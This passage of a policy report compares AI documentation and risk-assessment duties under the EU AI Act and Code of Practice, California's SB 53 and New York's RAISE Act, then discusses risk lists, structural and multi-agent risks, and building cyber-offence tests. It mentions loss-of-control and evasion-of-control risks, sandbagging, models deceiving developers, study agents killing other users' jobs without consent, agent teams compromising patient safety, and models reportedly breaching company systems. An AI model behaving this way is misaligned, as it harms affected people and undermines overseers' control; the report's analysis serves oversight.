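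The firm with 60 employees may use a simplified form. The amendment extended this option beyond small and medium-sized enterprises to "small mid-caps", companies that have recently outgrown that category. The European Commission's *Article 11* page confirms that notified bodies must accept the form. The form allows firms to provide the Annex IV elements "in a simplified manner" but does not remove any of them. Article 11 sets no deadline for the Commission to produce the form.

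### What the developer of a general-purpose model records

A frontier model has too many intended uses for its developer to document just one. *Annex XI* of the EU AI Act concentrates on how the developer made the model. Providers of general-purpose models must describe the tasks the model is meant for, its architecture and number of parameters, its training methods and data, the computation used to train it and its energy consumption. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

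For models with systemic risk, the annex adds three items. The developer must describe its evaluation strategies and results, including its criteria and metrics. It must describe any adversarial testing and any adaptation of the model, such as fine-tuning. Where relevant, it must explain how the software components fit together. These requirements lack detail for a subject as difficult as dangerous capabilities. A developer could report that the model scored 40% on a biology test without stating how many attempts it had, whether it could use the internet, or what human experts score.

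Article 53, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, requires providers to supply this file to the AI Office or national authorities only on request. They must also give companies that build on the model the information set out in the EU AI Act's *Annex XII*.

Developers who sign the Code can put all this into one Model Documentation Form in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*. Each item has three boxes that show whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or "downstream providers", meaning companies such as the recruitment firm. The recommended length is 20 words for the architecture and 400 for the training process.

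The form gives different readers different levels of precision. For example, training a model with 300 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10^25 operations, by the approximation C ≈ 6ND. The AI Office can obtain the parameter count and the training computation to two significant figures. National authorities can obtain only a parameter range, 100 to 500 billion, and the computation's order of magnitude, 10^25. The recruitment firm gets the parameter range and no figure for the computation.

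This is a reasonable way to protect trade secrets, but one of the boxes is hard to justify. The recruitment firm has to look for bias in its own system, yet only authorities receive the model developer's account of how it tried to detect bias in the training data. The firm can request further information it needs to comply with the Act, and a developer who has signed the Code should normally answer within 14 days, but it would be simpler to tick the third box.

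### The Model Report

Results from tests for dangerous capabilities go into the Model Report, not the form. Developers of models with systemic risk commit to writing this report under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. Besides describing the model, the developer must explain to the AI Office why it believes the model's risks are acceptable, which the other documents don't require.

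Under Measure 7.1, the developer describes the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances, how it trained the model, and how people use or will use the model. The developer also specifies how it intends the model to behave, including the principles the model should follow, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before any conversation). An official can then compare the intended behaviour with the test results.

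Measure 7.2 requires the justification itself. For the claim that the frontier model gives novices no substantial help with pathogens, the developer would explain why its evidence supports the claim and how large a safety margin it left for error. It must also identify foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. For example, the justification might hold only while the model cannot operate laboratory equipment, or while its filters block certain questions. These conditions are among the most useful parts of the report because they give the AI Office something specific to watch for. The developer must also describe how it decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

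Measure 7.3 requires the developer to report its risk estimates and every evaluation result relevant to understanding the risks. For each evaluation, the developer must explain the tasks, the scoring, how testers elicited the model's abilities and, where applicable, how the scores compare with human baselines. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when those abilities are fully elicited, which makes it harder to present a model's refusal to do a task as an inability to do it. Researchers have proposed STREAM, an even more detailed reporting standard for tests in chemistry and biology.

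The developer must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official reading them might discover that the model "failed" a biology task because it refused to answer or because a software error cut it off halfway. But if 10% of the transcripts contain such a fault, five random samples have only about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of including at least one, whereas 30 samples would have about a 96% chance. The AI Office can request more samples, and it should probably do so routinely, since transcripts are easy to send.

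Measure 7.3 also covers the safeguards and their limits, security against theft, and the developer's plans for the model over the next six months. Under Measure 7.4, the developer attaches any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, or justifies not using an independent evaluator. Measure 7.5 covers developments that change the risks more widely, such as a new training technique or a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to follow.

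Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification, such as a serious incident, new tools for the model or better test methods. If the developer's own change to the model triggers the update, it must finish the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months. This does not apply if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model is similar to or safer than one already judged safe.

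Measure 7.7 requires developers to give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, unredacted except where national security law requires it. If the AI Office believes that a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but must supply an interim report covering Measures 7.2 and 7.5 in the meantime. The interim report can leave out the test results, which fall under Measure 7.3, so the public could be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office sees them.

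The public gets far less information, because developers publish only a summary of the report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove commercially sensitive details from the summary. They keep detailed descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after release.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The 300-billion-parameter model described above would therefore fall under the EU's rules for systemic risk but outside California's law. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million.

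A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it identifies dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds, applies safeguards and protects the model from theft. It must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic information such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive information, but must describe and justify what they removed.

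"Catastrophic risk" here means the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Possible causes include help with weapons of mass destruction and a model escaping its developer's control. The definition excludes harm from a biased ranking tool, however many people the tool keeps out of work.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act initially differed more from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that the draft imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. On 27 March 2026, she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic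 risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Once the New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers must file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The law also creates an office with rule-making power within the state's Department of Financial Services, one of the departures from the Californian model that *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes. That office could eventually specify what a test summary must contain, which the New York and Californian statutes leave largely to the developer.

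Incident-reporting deadlines vary by jurisdiction. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, whereas New York allows 72 hours. The EU's Code sets deadlines by type of harm, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious damage to health or property.

Both state laws face federal opposition. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot itself repeal a state statute, but it gives companies a reason to delay spending on documents that a court or Congress might later make unnecessary.

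| | EU: high-risk system | EU: model with systemic risk, under the Code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Technical documentation in nine points | Model documentation and Model Report | Framework, transparency report, summaries of risk from internal use | Same framework and transparency report as California, plus filed disclosures and internal-use summaries |
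| When | Before sale, then kept up to date | Model Report by release, with a possible short delay; updates at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Transparency report by release; internal-use summaries every three months unless the developer sets another schedule | Similar to California, from 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives them | National authorities on request; a notified body for some products | AI Office | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for internal-use summaries and incidents | The public; the new office in the Department of Financial Services |
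| What is public | Not the technical file | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Framework and transparency report, with redactions | Framework and transparency report, with redactions |
| Test detail | Metrics, thresholds set beforehand, logs, signed reports, accuracy for groups | Relevant results, tasks, scoring, elicitation, baselines where applicable, at least five samples per evaluation | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | Same as California, unless the new office requires more |

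The EU receives much better evidence about a frontier model than the American laws make public, but only a few officials see it. Developers can comply with the American laws by publishing a summary that no outsider could check. A researcher who doubts the claim about pathogens needs public access to evidence as detailed as the EU's, which neither system currently provides.

### Models in use before release

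Most of these documents are due when a model goes on the market. But a developer might finish a model in March, use it internally to write software and run experiments, and release it in September. The model could cause harm during those six months, even with no outside users. An employee could misuse it, or a thief could copy it before its security was ready. If the model helps to build its successor, it could also introduce flaws that the developer fails to notice. The Code's definition of "insider threats" includes AI models as well as disgruntled staff.

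The Code only partly covers this period. The developer's general safety framework must take account of models it is developing or using, and the developer must run lighter evaluations at chosen points along the way. In its report on an earlier model, the developer must also outline its plans for the next six months, including how it will use other AI models in that work. But the Model Report on the new model, with its test results, is not due until September.

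SB 53 comes closer to filling the gap. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public does not see these summaries, and a developer that assessed its internal use only briefly will have little to summarise.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, has proposed a common report on internal use of AI models that could serve both the European and American regimes. Without one, a developer that has to describe the same unreleased model to officials in Brussels, Sacramento and New York will produce three documents that are hard to compare. To be useful, the report should at least identify the model and state when staff began using it, what it can do without human approval, which tests the developer ran before then, and what has gone wrong since.

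Developers have a fair concern about confidentiality, since a report on an unreleased model would interest competitors and foreign intelligence services, and each additional recipient increases the chance of a leak. This is a good reason to restrict the technical details to a few cleared officials, but a weaker reason to withhold from those officials that the company is already using a powerful model internally.

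### Does documentation just reward paperwork?

Companies often object that documentation costs too much and rewards whoever is best at filling in forms. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission estimated that meeting the Act's requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verifying compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500. The total is between 5% and 9% of the system's value.

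In a supporting study, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated a much higher cost of about €29,300 per system, assuming the company was not already doing any of the required work. Documentation and record-keeping accounted for only about €4,400 of this, compared with €10,700 for accuracy and robustness and €7,800 for human oversight. A company with no quality management system would pay a further €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. The recruitment firm should therefore spend far less on writing the file than on doing and managing the work it describes.

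These 2021 estimates are probably too low in places. The Commission made them before the final Act existed and before anyone knew how late the standards would be. In its November 2025 proposal to simplify the rules, it warned that such delays could significantly increase costs for businesses and public authorities. The estimates also exclude Model Reports, since the original proposal contained no duties for general-purpose models. A serious uplift study with hundreds of participants would cost many times more than writing up its results, but a frontier developer can afford both much more easily than a firm with 60 employees can afford a quality manager.

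The complaint about incentives is harder to answer with figures. A firm with a polished file and a discriminatory tool may even do better than an honest competitor whose file lists many known faults, because that list gives the authority more to question. Staff may also spend time writing about the product that they could have spent testing it.

Without a record, an authority has very little evidence to examine. If a rejected applicant complains in 2030 about a decision made in 2028, the tool may have changed several times, and running the current version would not show how the old one treated her. The authority needs the old version's number, test data, threshold and results. A record also makes dishonesty riskier. The AI Office can fine providers of the systems it supervises for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but without a record it would be hard to prove that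 they had done so.

The objection is stronger against descriptions that no outsider can verify than against primary evidence. If legislators want to cut the burden further, they should shorten the general accounts of design philosophy and keep the test logs, data descriptions, thresholds and random samples, so that someone who distrusts the developer can repeat the test and see whether they get the same result.

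## Which dangerous capabilities and structural risks a suite should cover

A Model Report gives results only for the risks the developer chose to examine. If nobody tests whether a frontier model can manipulate voters, the report will contain no evidence that it can. Legislators and companies have therefore written lists of what to assess, and the lists differ more than one might expect.

### The lists in force

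The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces Appendix 1 of the Code of Practice, which defines the four risks that developers must always assess. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk is the risk that a model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making a weapon much easier to build. Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

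These four are a minimum. Under Measure 2.1 of the Code by Samwald and colleagues, the developer also lists other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Examples in the appendix include major accidents, concentration of power and "non-human welfare". The developer then decides which of the listed risks are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. Because the developer makes this selection, a risk outside the four can easily be left out.

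The appendix also lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other factors that could create a systemic risk. The capabilities include long-horizon planning, evading human oversight and automating AI research. The propensities include discriminatory bias, colluding with other AI models, and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to legal duties. Developers don't have to run a separate test for each item. A test of long-horizon planning, for instance, provides evidence about both cyber offence and loss of control.

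California's definition of catastrophic risk is narrower. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the deaths, injuries or damage must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
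- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Because of the condition about oversight, the definition apparently excludes an attack on a hospital's network if a criminal directs the model step by step. It covers the same attack if the model acts on its own, even though the harm to patients is the same. The Code covers both cases.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California's law and the Code, uses the Code's four categories. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach and tracks only three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It lists five more areas, including sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in a test), as "research categories", which OpenAI studies without giving them the same thresholds.

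| | Code of Practice | SB 53 | OpenAI's framework for regulators | OpenAI's own framework, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Always assessed | Covered | Three tiers | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Always assessed | Covered | In the same tiers, but threat models still under research | Research category |
| Cyber offence | Always assessed | Only without meaningful human oversight | Three tiers | Tracked |
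| Loss of control | Always assessed | Covered | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | Several research categories |
| Manipulation | Always assessed | Not named | Named, but without defined tiers | Removed |
| Automated AI research | A source of risk, and part of loss of control | Not named | Part of loss of control | Tracked separately |

The company lists also change quickly. Google DeepMind expanded the risk domains in its framework in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

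The lists agree on biological and chemical weapons and, with California's qualification, on cyber offence. They disagree most about manipulation. OpenAI tells regulators that its approach to this risk is still exploratory, and that monitoring after release may address it better than testing before release. That position is hard to reconcile with the Code, which commits developers to evaluating their models for every systemic risk they identify, always including manipulation.

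The disagreement about automated AI research is more about when to act than whether to include it. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, at which it would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, is triggered either by an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or by a generation of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the second trigger comes too late, that OpenAI certifies the result itself, and that nobody has defined a "generational improvement". At five times the normal speed, the company could make 35 months of progress in seven months before the trigger applied. The post proposes halting when a model can complete, half the time, tasks that take a person two months, as measured by an independent body. OpenAI's first trigger could apply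 earlier, but whether an agent outperforms human scientists is no easier to measure than a generational improvement.

### Criteria for including a capability

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to the harm, and the harm must be severe enough. Somebody must be able to build a test that closely tracks the danger. The outcome must be "net new", meaning the same people could not have achieved it at the same scale and cost with the tools available in 2021. Finally, the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

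What a suite should cover depends on how high each harm threshold is set. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company's framework for regulators follows California and sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An accident that killed 500 people would therefore meet the regulatory framework's threshold but not the Preparedness Framework's.

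The baseline for measuring what AI adds matters just as much. SB 53 excludes harm from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form, but only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot excuse its own model because a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline has a similar effect. If the baseline moved forward every year, each new model would seem to add only a little risk, even if models had become much more dangerous overall.

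A suite should clearly cover cyber offence. An attack on hospitals or power grids could be severe, and the attacker needs only to find a flaw, write code to exploit it and break in. Few people had the skill to do this in 2021, and they worked slowly. Agent tasks measure the capability well, because the model either breaks in or does not. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that the company's Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios also reported that another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, so the path to harm is no longer just speculation.

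Manipulation is the disputed case. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, arguing that it does not fit the criteria and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society has to respond but denied that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. The framework's first version had a Critical threshold for content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interest. A model that could produce such content would be dangerous whatever society did.

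Election manipulation meets some of the criteria more clearly than others. It could do great and irreversible damage, but that damage is hard to express in deaths or dollars. Propaganda is old, though AI makes it cheap to hold personal conversations with millions of people at once. Researchers can measure how far a conversation shifts someone's opinion, but they can't run a trial on a real election.

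Suppose a candidate leads by 100,000 votes among 10 million voters, so a manipulator must switch just over 50,000 of them. If a conversation with the model changes one vote in 200, the manipulator needs about 10 million conversations, one for each voter, and someone would surely notice. If it changes one vote in 20, a million conversations are enough. A persuasion test can tell these two models apart, but it cannot show whether anyone could hold a million conversations. OpenAI is right that monitoring is needed, but this does not justify leaving out the test. OpenAI's own list already includes AI self-improvement, whose Critical threshold is at least as hard to measure.

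### Why the ranking tool needs a different list

None of this helps the firm that sells the CV-ranking tool. Recruiters see only a ranked list, so they could not use the tool to get instructions for a weapon even if the frontier model inside it could produce them. Testing the tool on chemistry would waste money that the firm needs for testing the tool's scores.

Bias and error are the main risks in a hiring tool because a wrong score leads directly to harm when a suitable applicant is denied an interview. This can happen without any prejudice, for example if the tool misreads CVs laid out in two columns. If it handles 2 million applications a year and wrongly rejects 1% of them, that is 20,000 wrong rejections a year.

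Bias would also fail OpenAI's "net new" criterion, because human recruiters discriminated long before 2021. The AI Act still protects applicants, since a woman who is denied a job through discrimination suffers the same wrong whether a person or a program caused it. Bias is much easier to measure than catastrophic risk, because the firm can estimate error rates from thousands of hiring decisions, whereas nobody can estimate the frequency of AI-assisted pandemics that way.

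The frontier model's developer may also test for discriminatory bias, because the Code lists it as a propensity. But the developer doesn't know which jobs the tool will be used for or what cut-off employers will set, so its results cannot replace the firm's own.

### What makes a risk structural

The harms discussed so far have each centred on a model or a tool. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that dividing risks into misuse and accidents misses those that come from incentives and from relations among many actors. Both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, when a criminal misused a technology or a system behaved in an unintended way. Taking a structural perspective means examining why that step had become likely.

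The European railway network before the First World War is a historical example of structural risk. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, its interlocking timetables helped cause the war by forcing governments to make fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies. If so, the railways contributed to the war without malfunctioning or being misused.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that AI can change the environment in which people make decisions, and that existing pressures can change how people build and use AI. As an example of the first, AI could make nuclear submarines easier to track, which could tempt a frightened government to strike first. In both cases, the level of risk would stay roughly the same if only one person or company behaved differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what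 set it off.

Later work has kept this idea and broken it down further. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, draws on the same work and makes the same objection to sorting risks into accidents and misuse. For systems of several AI agents, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and others separates miscoordination, conflict and collusion, all of which are in the Code's list of propensities. In practice, accidents, misuse and structural risks overlap, since a disaster often involves both bad incentives and a careless engineer. For choosing tests, it is enough to ask whether fixing one model would remove most of the risk.

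### A race that weakens safety checks

In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators found that the car's vision system, which commentators had first blamed, detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. A test of the vision system would have given a good result, but engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that sensitive braking would make the car look bad compared with its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

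Developers of frontier models face similar pressure. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a model with dangerous capabilities and weaker protection. It attaches sensible conditions: the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must announce it publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the competitor's. But if every developer adopted this clause, the others could lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful one.

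Capability tests cannot detect a race between companies, because a model's score is the same whether its safeguards are strong or weak. Regulators could instead track testing conditions by requiring developers to report how many days their evaluators had with the final model, which planned tests they skipped, and which thresholds they had changed since the last release. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. If the time fell from 20 days to 12 and then to 5 at several companies, the AI Office would have evidence of a race even if every model had passed.

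### Many firms relying on one model

Suppose three employers each use a ranking tool that wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applicants. If the tools' errors are independent, the chance that all three reject the same suitable person is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If the tools are built on the same model and make identical errors, that chance rises to 100 in 1,000, although each firm's test would still show an error rate of 10%.

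An authority could measure the difference directly by sending the same set of test CVs to every tool on the market:

overlap = share rejected by every tool ÷ product of the tools' separate rejection rates

The overlap is 1 if errors are independent and, in this example, 100 if they are identical. Real tools would fall in between, because firms adapt the model differently and employers set different cut-offs. No provider can calculate the overlap alone, since it cannot run its competitors' tools.

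Identical behaviour can also cause crowding. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment with groups of nine agents. To complete all eight jobs, a group had to send at least six requests to option A and at least two to option B. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same number in their prompts. In another, the researchers redistributed the same prompts so that each agent in a group saw a different number. For one model, agents chose A almost equally often in both conditions (158 and 160 times out of 216), but with mixed numbers nine of the 24 groups completed every job. The researchers had changed only which agents worked together, so testing the agents one at a time would have shown almost no difference.

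### Agents that share a resource

People increasingly give tasks to AI agents that share a calendar, budget or codebase with other people's agents. The agents may each serve their own user sensibly and still leave the group worse off. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured this with up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs of each arrangement per scenario.

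The scenarios come from four environments. In one, between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. In the others, patients need urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, programmers want their changes merged before a deadline, and groups of people order food or book trips together. The study compared a single coordinator serving all users with a team of agents, one for each user, that could message one another. Some teams had to work without messages.

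| Environment | What the score measures | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the optimum | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code | Value of merged changes, as a share of the optimum | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

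In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. Without messages, the teams sharing a computing budget reached 7% of the optimum with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

Larger teams did worse partly because many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher group scores, so a suite that reported only the group's total would reward it.

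A coordinator receives all the information at once, which explains only part of the gap. When facts arrived over several calls, an agent on the team eventually had every relevant fact in 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed to book a patient in time. Better instructions raised the clinic teams' success rate with Opus 5 from 71% to 95%, well above the coordinator's. The gap is therefore not a fixed property of the model, and a score means little unless the report includes the instructions and communication rules.

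The results also call for caution because language models helped write the scenarios and judged whether agents had consented or made things up, and the researchers did not check those judgments against human ones. However, the researchers calculated the main scores mechanically from the logs, so those scores do not depend on the models' judgments. Another limitation is that the experiments measured lost work and missed appointments, which are far less severe than a catastrophe.

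### When safe agents make a less safe team

A team of agents can go wrong even when they all work for the same person towards the same goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers. They ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

In one task, the agents wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested the finished program on another 100, 28 of them sepsis cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

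No program could do both. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients, which gives an average cost of at least

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and the teams tended to save money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

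The other programming task shows that more capable models do not always make worse teams. The agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 points for the other models. A regulator could not have predicted the team result on one task from the single-agent score alone, or from the team result on another task alone.

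Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice that it harmed patients, or fix it if they noticed. Adjusting for these three behaviours shrank the single agents' average advantage from 24 points to 4. This is good evidence but not proof, because the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, and the model that labelled them had access to each run's outcome. On the recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

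Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. Developers could document this arrangement, and evaluators could test the team with and without it.

A badly organised team of agents is only partly a structural problem, because a single company runs it and can reorganise it. The study matters for structural risk because it shows that safety results for one agent do not carry over to a group, even in the easiest case, where all the agents are copies of one model and have the same goal.

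### Reach and monitoring after release

Under the Future of Life Institute text of the Code, a model's reach can increase a systemic risk, so developers should consider how many businesses and end-users it has, including people who use it through another company's product. If developers counted only direct customers, the recruitment firm would count as one even if its tool scored millions of CVs.

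Reach matters because a tiny failure rate can still produce many failures:

expected failures = number of uses × probability of failure per use

Suppose a model gives a seriously harmful answer once in a million conversations. At 10,000 conversations a day, this happens about once every 100 days. At 50 million a day, the same model with the same test score gives 50 such answers a day.

To measure how far a market depends on one model, an authority could add up the squares of the models' market shares. User numbers do not show this. If three models supply 70%, 20% and 10% of employers, the sum is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, so two employers chosen at random have about a 54% chance of using the same model. With equal shares, the chance would be about 33%. A high figure is a reason to examine the leading model's errors more closely, though it is not evidence that the model is bad.

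Under the Code, developers monitor a model from its release until they withdraw it. OpenAI lists automated detection, human review and investigations among its methods. Monitoring can find problems that no test anticipated, but each developer mainly sees its own model. For example, if agents from three companies compete for appointments at the same clinic, only the clinic's booking system has a record of all three.

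This makes the operators of shared platforms important. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders and bookings with a platform rule that stopped agents from checking out until they had read their messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns honoured the user's request, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule. An operator could introduce such a rule without any developer changing its model. It could also count how often agents override other users' choices, which would give authorities a measure that no developer can produce alone.

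Incident reports are less useful here. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary of critical safety incidents. According to the text from AGORA, such an incident must involve death, bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This definition would not cover a labour market in which every employer rejects the same people.

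### Should structural risks be in a mandatory suite?

The case for including structural risks is strongest for interacting agents. The Code already requires evaluators to match the way people are expected to use the model, and developers now sell tools that run whole teams of agents. The Code also lists miscoordination as a propensity, and researchers have shown that they can build repeatable tests of it that a computer scores from the logs. If the law required only a written discussion, a developer could comply by writing that it had considered interactions, without ever running more than one agent.

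Opponents can reply that these results depend heavily on the setting. Different remedies helped at the clinic and with group orders, and a team of identical models may behave differently from the mix of models on a real platform. Nobody knows what score would be acceptable. The tests also take a lot of time and computation. Paliskara and colleagues report that running every arrangement once through 74 of their scenarios takes about 370 hours and 5.4 billion tokens. A frontier developer has the resources for that, but most academic researchers do not, so few outsiders could check the results.

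The case against having a suite cover races between developers and dependence on one model is stronger, because there is no test to mandate. A developer cannot measure how much its competitors are rushing, and failing a model because too many employers had bought it would punish the developer for other people's choices. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that such risks often require coordinated action through shared norms and institutions.

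It therefore makes sense for developers and authorities to divide the work. A mandatory suite should include a few tests of groups of agents, run under fixed rules alongside a single-agent comparison. Developers should report the results without a pass mark until there is more experience with these tests. They should also document how long they spent testing, any changes to their thresholds and how many users they have. Authorities should measure concentration and overlapping errors themselves, since only they can demand data from the whole market.

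The AI Office could start on this without waiting for a new Code. Measure 2.1 requires developers to consider relevant information from the Office when they compile their list of risks. If the Office sent them the results on teams of agents, a developer that tested only single agents would have to explain why it had not tested teams.

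## How a dangerous-capability test suite is built

Once a capability is on the list, evaluators have to turn a phrase like "cyber offence" into tasks that a model can pass or fail. They first state the decision the test will inform, write a threat model, define the ability they want to measure, and choose or write the tasks. They then decide how to grade the tasks, elicit the model's best performance, obtain a baseline for comparison, and set in advance what the scores will mean. Evaluators may be tempted to start with the tasks because they can download a public question set in minutes.

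Governments already want tests of cyber offence. In August 2026, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Suppose the developer of the frontier model sets out to build a suite of these tests.

### The decision and the threat model

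The developer has a version of the model that can run commands on a computer, and must decide whether to sell it to everyone or only to vetted security firms. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the EU), recommends settling an evaluation's purpose first, because it affects every later choice. The developer needs to know whether the model could help an attacker complete an attack that would otherwise fail. If it only wanted to know whether the new model was better than the old one, a much cheaper test would do.

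A developer that tests only the chat version of a model, with all safeguards on, learns about the safeguards but almost nothing about what thieves could do with a stolen copy of the model.

For the threat model, imagine four criminals with ordinary IT skills who want to lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom. They have to get into the network, extend their access from one account to the rest, find the records system and disable the backups. Suppose they would manage three of these steps 80% of the time, but could extend their access only 5% of the time:

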